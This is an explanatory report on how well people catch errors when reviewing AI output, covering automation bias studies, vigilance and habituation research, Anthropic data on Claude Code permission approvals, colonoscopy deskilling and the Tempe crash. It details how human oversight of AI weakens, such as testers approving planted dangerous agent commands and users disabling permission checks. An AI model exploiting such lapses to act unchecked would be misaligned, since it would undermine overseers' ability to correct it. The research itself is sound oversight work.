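Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission errors. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, a clerk approves a draft that says 30 June when the notice on her desk gives a different date. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them. For example, an enquirer mentions that he has stopped opening his post, the assistant drafts a correct answer about forms, and the clerk approves it without considering whether he needs help.

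Most of the experiments below measure commission errors, probably because researchers can easily plant a wrong recommendation and count how many people accept it. Omission errors may matter more in a pilot with hard stops. If the assistant fails to pass a dangerous case to a person, the reviewer sees what looks like an ordinary draft and has to notice the danger without any warning.

### Experiments with wrong advice

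An experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023 became a standard example of automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score for how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

When the system's suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The system was simulated and was wrong on 30% of the later cases, so these figures cannot be applied to ordinary practice.

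Newer trials use language models, which explain their answers in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

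Physicians offered unaltered ChatGPT recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. Only three of the second group's six cases contained errors, however. If that group matched the first group's average on the other three, it averaged about 62% on the flawed ones. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional, and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The effect on physicians who read a flawed recommendation was therefore probably larger than the difference between the two averages.

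The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that made this comparison. Correct AI support greatly increased their chances of a correct decision, while incorrect support made them less accurate than they were unaided.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites its sources. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. This order should weaken anchoring, because the physicians had already committed to an answer.

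Even so, physicians gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers they had reached in cases where CORA was wrong. When they thought that none of the citations supported CORA's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that at least one did, they kept it in only eight of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians may also be less sure of themselves on questions where citations can appear to support a wrong answer. Still, the difference is large, and it involves citations, which developers add to make answers easier to check.

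The study's counts also give something close to a catch rate. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases. The physicians had answered 48 of those 92 correctly on their own, but after they saw CORA's answer, their final answers were right in only 31 (34% of the 92).

Some studies report much lower rates of automation bias, partly because they calculate it differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement to follow a wrong AI estimate. In 29 others, they corrected a wrong initial judgement. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

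The 7% is calculated over all assessments, including those in which the AI was right and automation bias could not have done any harm. Calculated the same way, the rate for physicians who used CORA would be about 2%, since they gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 17 of 736 cases. But this was possible in only 48 of those cases, which makes the rate 35%. An agency that wants to know whether its clerks will stop an error needs a rate calculated only over the cases where automation bias could do harm.

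### Do overseers correct discriminatory recommendations?

Organisations often rely on human review to prevent discrimination as well as mistakes. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether it prevents discrimination, working in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and participants earned more if the applicant they chose had performed well.

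One group of participants decided alone. A second saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. A third saw those of a "fair" AI that used neither characteristic. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and showed how it had graded each characteristic.

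Participants followed the generic AI and the fair AI equally often. They tended to favour women over men without AI, discriminated against women with the generic AI, and showed no gender difference with the fair AI. But the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

When the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following either AI would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed "algorithm aversion", an unwillingness to follow automated advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. Still, the AI's modest influence on each choice was enough to reverse the direction of gender bias across thousands of choices.

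Other research has found that reviewers defer to AI much more. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with simulated language models that preferred applicants of certain races. Participants followed even moderately biased recommendations up to 90% of the time. Averaging the results of the two experiments would be meaningless because they set different tasks and 90% is the highest rate, not a typical one. In both experiments, reviewers failed to correct the bias, whether they followed the AI closely or often ignored it.

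Closer attention from individual reviewers is probably the wrong remedy for discriminatory recommendations. In follow-up interviews, the Italian and German professionals said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation. Even a fair-minded reviewer who sees the system recommend a man over a woman can't tell from that one pair whether it would have recommended the woman if their genders had been swapped. An auditor can find out by running the swapped pair through the system a few thousand times.

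### When people and AI do better together

Ignoring AI advice would usually be a mistake, despite these results. The accuracy of physicians who used CORA rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing its advice, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The physicians do less well in the next comparison. The last row of the table is calculated from the study's counts of when CORA and the physicians were right.

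| Who answered | Correct answers out of 736 |
|---|---:|
| Physicians alone | 521 (70.8%) |
| Physicians with CORA | 608 (82.6%) |
| CORA alone | 644 (87.5%) |

The physicians' final answers were right in 31 cases where CORA was wrong, but wrong in 67 cases where CORA was right. Accepting every answer from CORA would have produced fewer errors on these questions than human review did.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining them was more useful when the person was better than the AI to begin with, while adding a person to a better AI often reduced performance.

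Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using an almost entirely different set of studies. They gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers and expressed each difference in standard deviations to compare studies that used different scoring scales. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of those without it.

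The combination of person and AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The equivalent shortfall in 2024 was 0.23. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed this comparison, because few experiments test the AI by itself. If a pilot doesn't test it separately either, managers may see that clerks write better replies with the assistant but never find out whether the clerks' edits improve its drafts.

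Vaccaro and colleagues also found that AI helped people most when it was better than they were. This is consistent with the 2024 finding. A weak chess player who gets advice from a strong program will play much better than before, but will still lose games that the program would have won alone.

It would be unwise to use the meta-analysis to predict the result of any one pilot, because its studies differ greatly and its average mixes speed, accuracy and creative quality. Another weakness is that AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each step.

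Medical trials with language models show a similar pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Later trials have found more benefit from collaboration. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion, but they were not clearly better than the AI alone.

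Simple arithmetic shows why a reviewer can make a good system worse. Review reduces the number of errors only if reviewers repair more wrong outputs than they spoil correct ones:

*error rate × catch rate > (1 − error rate) × rate of spoiling correct outputs*

Clerks' own mistakes matter more as an assistant improves. Suppose 1% of the agency's 400 daily drafts are wrong and clerks catch and repair 45% of those, or 1.8 a day. If they also introduce a mistake into 0.5% of the 396 correct drafts, they spoil about two a day, and the public receives slightly more wrong replies than it would without review. If 10% of the drafts were wrong, the same clerks would fix 18 a day and spoil fewer than two.

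But counting errors equally can make review look less useful than it is. If the 1.8 repaired replies would have wrongly told people they couldn't claim a benefit, and the two spoiled ones contain the wrong opening hours, review is still well worth having. Many of the experiments also study people who use AI to make their own decisions, whereas a clerk who only approves or rejects drafts has fewer chances to spoil a good one.

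People and AI are most likely to do better together when each contributes something the other lacks. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better than other combinations, including when compared with the better of the two working alone. The researchers call this finding exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways. But it makes sense, because an adviser who remembers a client's call can add a fact that was never in the transcript, while a clerk who has only the assistant's draft and its source has little to add.

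*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA, also offers some reassurance from real consultations. A computer program could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had received the chatbot's help from the notes of those who had not, which suggests that the physicians weren't simply copying what it had written. This is a reason not to assume that every effect seen in a laboratory will appear in practice. The trial does not measure how many errors those physicians would have caught, and similar notes could contain the same mistakes.

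### Do expertise and explanations help?

Reviewers with more expertise in the task usually miss fewer errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. However, the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The most experienced radiologists in the mammography study kept more than twice as much of their accuracy as the least experienced. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect AI outputs more often. But even the best of these groups missed many errors, so an agency can't solve the problem just by choosing senior reviewers.

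Experience or training with AI does not reliably help reviewers catch errors. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between how much participants had used AI agents and how many defects they fixed. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of AI training and still scored much lower when the advice was flawed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions research suggesting that AI tools bring greater benefits when physicians also receive AI training. Both findings can be true, because training may help people use good advice without helping them recognise bad advice.

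The evidence on explanations appears contradictory. In *AutoAnalysis*, people gained more from AI when it explained its answers. But *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained significant errors. The generic AI still influenced the Italian and German professionals even though they could see exactly how much it had marked an applicant down for being a woman.

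A likely reason is that explanations make people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it is right. This raises average performance when the AI is mostly right, so a study that measures averages will find a benefit. But reviewers need to find the cases in which the AI is wrong, and in those cases a persuasive explanation does harm. CORA's citations had both effects. When CORA was right and the physician was wrong, physicians accepted its answer in 77% of cases if they thought a citation supported it and in 34% if they did not.

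Explanations are most useful to a reviewer when they make an independent check faster. If the agency's assistant puts the relevant sentence from the guidance beside each deadline, a clerk can spot a miscopied date in seconds. But if the guidance is out of date, the quotation will make the wrong deadline look more certain, and the clerk will need another source to catch the error.

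## How does reviewers' attention change over hours, weeks and months?

Most experiments on missed errors last an hour or two, but a clerk at the invented agency may read drafts for months. Her catch rate on the first morning may be a poor guide to her rate that afternoon or the following spring. She may lose concentration during a shift, get used to good drafts over several weeks, and after some months forget how to write the replies herself. These changes have different causes and can happen together, so managers can't tell from a falling catch rate alone which are happening.

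### Within a shift

During the Second World War, radar operators searching for submarines missed more echoes as their shifts went on. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, reproduced the problem in the laboratory. In the experiment reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step a second, for two hours. The pointer jumped two steps at once twelve times in each half hour, and they had to report each jump. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and roughly a quarter or more in each half hour after that. This fall in detection during continuous watching is called the vigilance decrement.

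Psychologists still disagree about its cause. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argue in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* that watching uses up mental effort faster than people can restore it. They note that detection falls faster when signals are harder to distinguish, and that people find these tasks tiring. Others blame underload, where too little happens to hold a person's attention. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015) combine the two ideas in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*. They suggest that people's capacity stays the same but they gradually lose control of it, so more of it goes to daydreaming. The cause matters in practice because extra work might help a bored clerk but would probably make things worse for an exhausted one.

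Unlike the people watching Mackworth's clock, who had nothing to do between jumps and knew exactly what a jump looked like, a clerk reviewing AI drafts always has something to read and doesn't know what the next error will look like. She can also go back over a sentence, whereas the watchers couldn't slow the pointer down. The clock task is more like watching an agent's log scroll past or supervising a self-driving car from the driver's seat. The agency therefore can't apply Mackworth's percentages to its clerks, but a clerk probably reads her ninetieth draft of the day less carefully than her ninth.

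Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the company's coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, researchers replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

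Fatigue may explain only part of this decline. Anthropic reports it by number of prompts rather than by time, and after 50 harmless requests a tester has had a lot of practice at approving them. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may also have been answering quickly from the start. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why an automated check would replace most approvals. Still, the danger was visible in the prompt, and 910 of the 1,053 testers approved the command.

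### When errors are rare

Even an alert reviewer tends to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people gave up in less time than they typically needed to find one.

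Some of these misses were accidental responses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people take back an answer they had just given, and the effect largely disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* that many misses remained in a more realistic luggage search. At the agency, a delay before sending would help a clerk who clicks "approve" and notices the wrong date a second later, but not one who stopped reading before she reached the date.

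A lower catch rate doesn't necessarily mean more errors reach the public. The table applies the miss rates from the luggage experiment to the agency's 400 daily drafts. The real rates would differ because a clerk isn't searching for a known object in a picture.

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Wrong drafts a day | Share missed | Wrong replies sent a day |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 200 | 7% | 14 |
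| 10% | 40 | 16% | 6.4 |
| 1% | 4 | 30% | 1.2 |

The public gets fewer wrong replies as the assistant improves, even though clerks catch a smaller share of the errors. But the agency's estimates of how many errors the assistant makes become less reliable. Suppose managers measure a catch rate of 84% when one draft in ten is wrong, and keep using it after the assistant has improved. When 1% of drafts are wrong, clerks will find 2.8 of the four errors made each day, but managers who divide 2.8 by 0.84 will estimate only 3.3. An agency that wants to use a catch rate in a stage gate should measure it when errors are about as rare as they will be in normal use.

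### Approvals of AI-written code over several months

The prevalence effect depends on how often errors occur, whereas habituation is a loss of scrutiny that builds up over many uneventful reviews. The most direct evidence on habituation to AI output comes from software development. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from June, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed to public software projects by AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. Together they submitted 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025.

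The researchers divided each person's reviews into an early and a late half. Reviewers approved the code in 30.1% of the early reviews and 36.8% of the late ones. They could also ask for changes or just leave a comment, so the other reviews were not rejections. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change.

The rise in the approval rate looks larger when the reviews are divided into tenths by experience. Reviewers approved 27.9% in the first tenth and 42.4% in the last, a difference of 14.5 percentage points. This is broadly consistent with the comparison of halves, since a steady rise that produced a 6.7-point gap between the halves would produce a gap of about 12 points between the first and last tenths.

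Reviewers also wrote less. The average number of inline comments, which are attached to particular lines of code, fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the number of words in them fell by 28%. Reviewers requested changes in 11.2% of reviews in the first tenth and 5.6% in the last.

Approval of the agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written changes to the same projects, and approval of those changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. These monthly averages don't track individual reviewers, but they make it unlikely that reviewers had lowered their standards for all code.

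However, it doesn't rule out the possibility that the AI code got better. Developers updated the agents during 2025, and an improvement would raise approval of the agents' code without affecting approval of human-written code. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. They found that the typical size of a proposed change stayed about the same, but size doesn't measure quality.

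Yu and colleagues still favour habituation, mainly because reviewers commented less. They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect the code just as closely. However, comments are a poor measure of inspection. Reviewers usually comment on things they want to question or change, so better code gives them less to comment on. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, as one would expect under either explanation.

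The researchers estimated separately how approval changed with experience and with calendar date for 343 reviewers, and experience seemed to matter more. This is some evidence that the updates don't explain everything, because they would have given everybody better code at about the same time. But each reviewer gained experience as time passed, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, which is very few for separating the two effects. Reviewers may also have learned which jobs the agents did well and given them more of those.

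The median delay before a review also grew, from 3.9 hours in the early half to 13.5 in the late half. This figure includes all the time a proposed change spent waiting, so a growing backlog is a more likely explanation than slower reading. The backlog could also have encouraged quick approvals. To find out whether scrutiny fell, someone would have to count the faults that reviewers missed in samples of early and late approvals.

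### When it makes sense to check less

Checking less can be sensible if a system has improved. A simple model shows when a check is worth its cost:

*error probability × chance of catching the error × cost of a miss > cost of checking*

Suppose a clerk takes three minutes to check a draft and would catch 60% of errors, and a missed error does as much harm, on average, as wasting 100 minutes of someone's time. If 10% of drafts are wrong, each check saves an average of 10% × 60% × 100 = 6 minutes, which is more than the three it takes. If only 1% are wrong, each check saves just 0.6 minutes. Checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below 3 ÷ (60% × 100), or 5%.

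The threshold depends on how much harm an error could do. If an error could make somebody lose a benefit, and the agency counts that loss as 2,000 minutes, checking is worthwhile whenever more than 0.25% of drafts are wrong. A clerk who skims replies about opening hours and carefully reads replies about benefits may therefore be using her time well. If she skims everything at the same speed, the assistant's improvement probably doesn't justify it.

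The model is less reassuring when each clerk applies it alone, because she spends the three minutes checking, but most of the harm from a missed error falls on a stranger who loses the benefit. If the only consequence for her is an awkward ten-minute conversation with her manager, checking is worth her time only when more than half the drafts are wrong. Even a diligent clerk could reach this conclusion, especially if her manager counts how many drafts she clears each day.

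Extra reviewers can weaken the incentive further. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong and two clerks are each supposed to check every draft. If a clerk's colleague will independently catch 60% of errors, her own check makes a difference only for the other 40%. Its average benefit falls from 6 minutes to 2.4, less than the 3 minutes the check takes. She can reasonably skip the check if her colleague does it, but if both clerks reason this way, neither will check the drafts.

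A clerk also has to estimate the error rate from the errors she notices. Suppose 4% of drafts are wrong, which is below the 5% threshold, so she starts skimming and her catch rate falls from 60% to 15%. She used to find 2.4 errors per 100 drafts and now finds 0.6, so the assistant seems to make only a quarter as many errors as before. If its error rate then rises to 10%, she should go back to checking carefully. But while skimming she will find only 1.5 errors per 100 drafts, fewer than she found when the assistant was better and she was checking carefully.

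The agreement rate would be equally misleading, as it can be at Utah's gates. If clerks never rejected a correct draft, the agreement rate would rise from 97.6% when they checked carefully and 4% of drafts had errors to 98.5% when they skimmed and 10% had errors.

A clerk deciding whether to check a draft also leaves out the check's value as evidence. If she finds nothing wrong, she may feel that she has wasted three minutes, but managers can use that result as part of the case for reducing review, provided she really checked. Even if most checks aren't worth the clerks' time, the agency may need many of them before it can decide on wider use.

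### From approving actions to interrupting them

People who use coding agents can often decide how much to check. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users of Claude Code with different amounts of experience. Users with about 750 sessions let the agent run without any manual approvals in over 40% of sessions, about twice the share among new users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

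Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do it differently, letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence for it. Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, while someone who has turned approvals off has to interrupt. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people stopped fewer bad actions overall.

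People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with safety. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other people interrupted because they had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. To judge whether people are monitoring effectively, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions those people stopped and how many they missed.

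The comparison has other limits. People who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the beginning than people who gave up after ten. The default setting at the time required approval for each action, so some of the change may reflect users finding the setting they preferred. Users may also have intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

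Anthropic later reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run automatically. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone proves little. But together with the test in which people accepted most of the dangerous commands, it suggests that users approve many requests out of habit, without reading them carefully.

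Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve, compared with 3% of individual actions. This could be a sensible use of attention, since a plan gives them more to think about than a request to open a file. But they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39%, like the 3%, doesn't measure the share of problems they catch.

These data suggest that experienced users give up much of their step-by-step approval, and that at least some replace it with monitoring. It is unclear how well they monitor. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who move from doing a task to watching it can lose track of what is happening, which makes it harder to step in at the right moment. In a pilot, a reviewer who turns off approvals also moves the system to a later stage without passing the stage gate. If managers don't record that setting, they may believe they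 are evaluating pre-release review when much of the work is released with only monitoring.

### Skill loss over months

A reviewer may also become worse at the underlying task. Mitchell and colleagues trace this concern to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation". As a system takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared when it fails. A clerk who approves drafts all year may forget why a certain group qualifies for a fee waiver, and then fail to notice when a reply leaves the waiver out.

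The best-known evidence from medical AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps in late 2021. Afterwards, the system was on some days and off on others. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, and compared those from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the system.

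Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before their centres introduced the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 unassisted procedures (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection remained lower after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and it fell at all four centres.

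The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and suggested that busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may therefore not have been twice as busy overall, but the patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

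Some of the fall may also have been due to chance. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been unusually high for a few months. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancerous, was almost the same before and after. This is somewhat reassuring, but advanced adenomas were rare, so the study could easily have missed a modest change.

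Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They might instead have changed their habits in a way that hurt their performance when the AI was off. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the study, suggest that doctors move their attention to other parts of the job when a tool reliably does one part for them. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it dangerous only if hospitals don't preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool fails or misleads them. In reply, Budzyń and two colleagues described the original study as "hypothesis-generating".

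A newer trial found no lasting loss in how often doctors detected a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
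|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they were using AI. Their detection rate still looked higher after the AI was removed, but the improvement almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did very few procedures in that phase. The experienced doctors showed no significant change at any point, although a fall of about five percentage points can't be ruled out.

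Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If both results are right, doctors may search less carefully while they are used to having help, then recover when it is gone. That would be a problem of attention rather than a lasting loss of skill. But the studies also counted different things, and the Norwegian one would not have detected a decline in finding very small polyps.

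The evidence on trainees is thinner. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that learning with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, but their study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the study by Budzyń and colleagues. It is therefore too early to say that medical AI generally makes doctors less skilled, and much too early to say how quickly clerks might lose skills by using AI.

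The Polish results do show how a pilot could choose the wrong baseline. After the AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures with it and 22.4% without it, so it appeared to help. But before it was introduced, they had found them in 28.4%. The AI may not have caused the decline, but an evaluator who looked only at the later period would miss it. Similarly, the agency should measure how well its clerks write replies before the pilot begins. After six months of relying on the assistant, they may write worse without it, which would make the assistant look better than it is.

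### The Tempe crash

Reviewers' inattention can be fatal when a test relies on one person to notice a failure and act within seconds. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber self-driving car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car to one.

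According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at 45 miles an hour. The software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a crash was imminent, avoiding one would have required harder braking than its design allowed. Uber had designed the system to rely on the operator in such an emergency, and had turned off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking.

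The operator was looking down towards her phone until about one second before impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Transport Topics reports that she had been watching a video and was only about 45 minutes into her shift. She was on her second lap of an established test route, and the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The vigilance decrement is therefore a poor explanation on its own. Investigators ruled out fatigue and found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. They called this a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying close attention to a system they expect to work.

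Uber had reason not to assume that its self-driving system would keep working. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Most were minor rear-end collisions, but once an operator had to take control to avoid a head-on crash. That intervention showed that human monitoring could work, but it didn't guarantee that the next operator would be watching.

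The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or reduce its severity. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, and that the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed. Visual Expert, a consultant's website, calls these conclusions "highly surprising", since research shows that even fairly short periods of monitoring an automated vehicle reduce vigilance.

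The objection holds for the design of the test. The operator was responsible for watching the road, but Uber could have predicted that some operators would stop watching and should have made that failure less dangerous. After the crash, the company made Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking available while its own software was driving, which gave the car another way to stop if the operator looked away.

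## What keeps human review effective?

After the Tempe crash, Uber gave its test cars a second way to stop. A pilot project needs backups too, but managers can also help reviewers catch more errors. Airports have tested some ways of doing this on a large scale. Other measures are recommendations with little or no direct evidence from people who review AI output. Managers should start by planting known errors, because the results will help them judge whether their other measures work.

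### Planting known errors

Managers can hide known errors, called seeded errors, among the ordinary cases and work out what share the reviewers catch. Seeding may also keep reviewers searching, because errors become less rare.

Airports use threat image projection, in which an X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger write in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that screeners get a message when they catch a projected threat, miss one, or flag a bag that has none.

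*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyses about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compares the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more projected threats also did better in the covert tests. Overall, however, screeners caught 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the projected ones. Seeded errors are therefore useful for tracking a review team's performance over time, but they probably overstate how many real errors it catches.

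Some evidence also suggests that people notice threats better when threats are more frequent. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) reports an experiment with simulated security cameras in which people missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours, and a smaller share when more appeared. Any benefit from seeding may end when the seeding stops, so an agency can't assume that the catch rate it measured with seeds will hold without them.

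Suppose the invented agency plants two seeds a day for 20 working days, and its clerks catch 28 of the 40. The estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 54% to 83%. If the clerks also found 14 real errors that month, the assistant probably made about 20, with a range of 17 to 26 based on that interval. With four times as many seeds and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 62% to 77%.

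Forty seeds provide very little information about any one clerk. If four clerks see ten each and one of them catches seven, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from 35% to 93%. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 projected threats per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone, which took 214 threats on average. At ten seeds a month, a clerk would need ten months to reach even 100.

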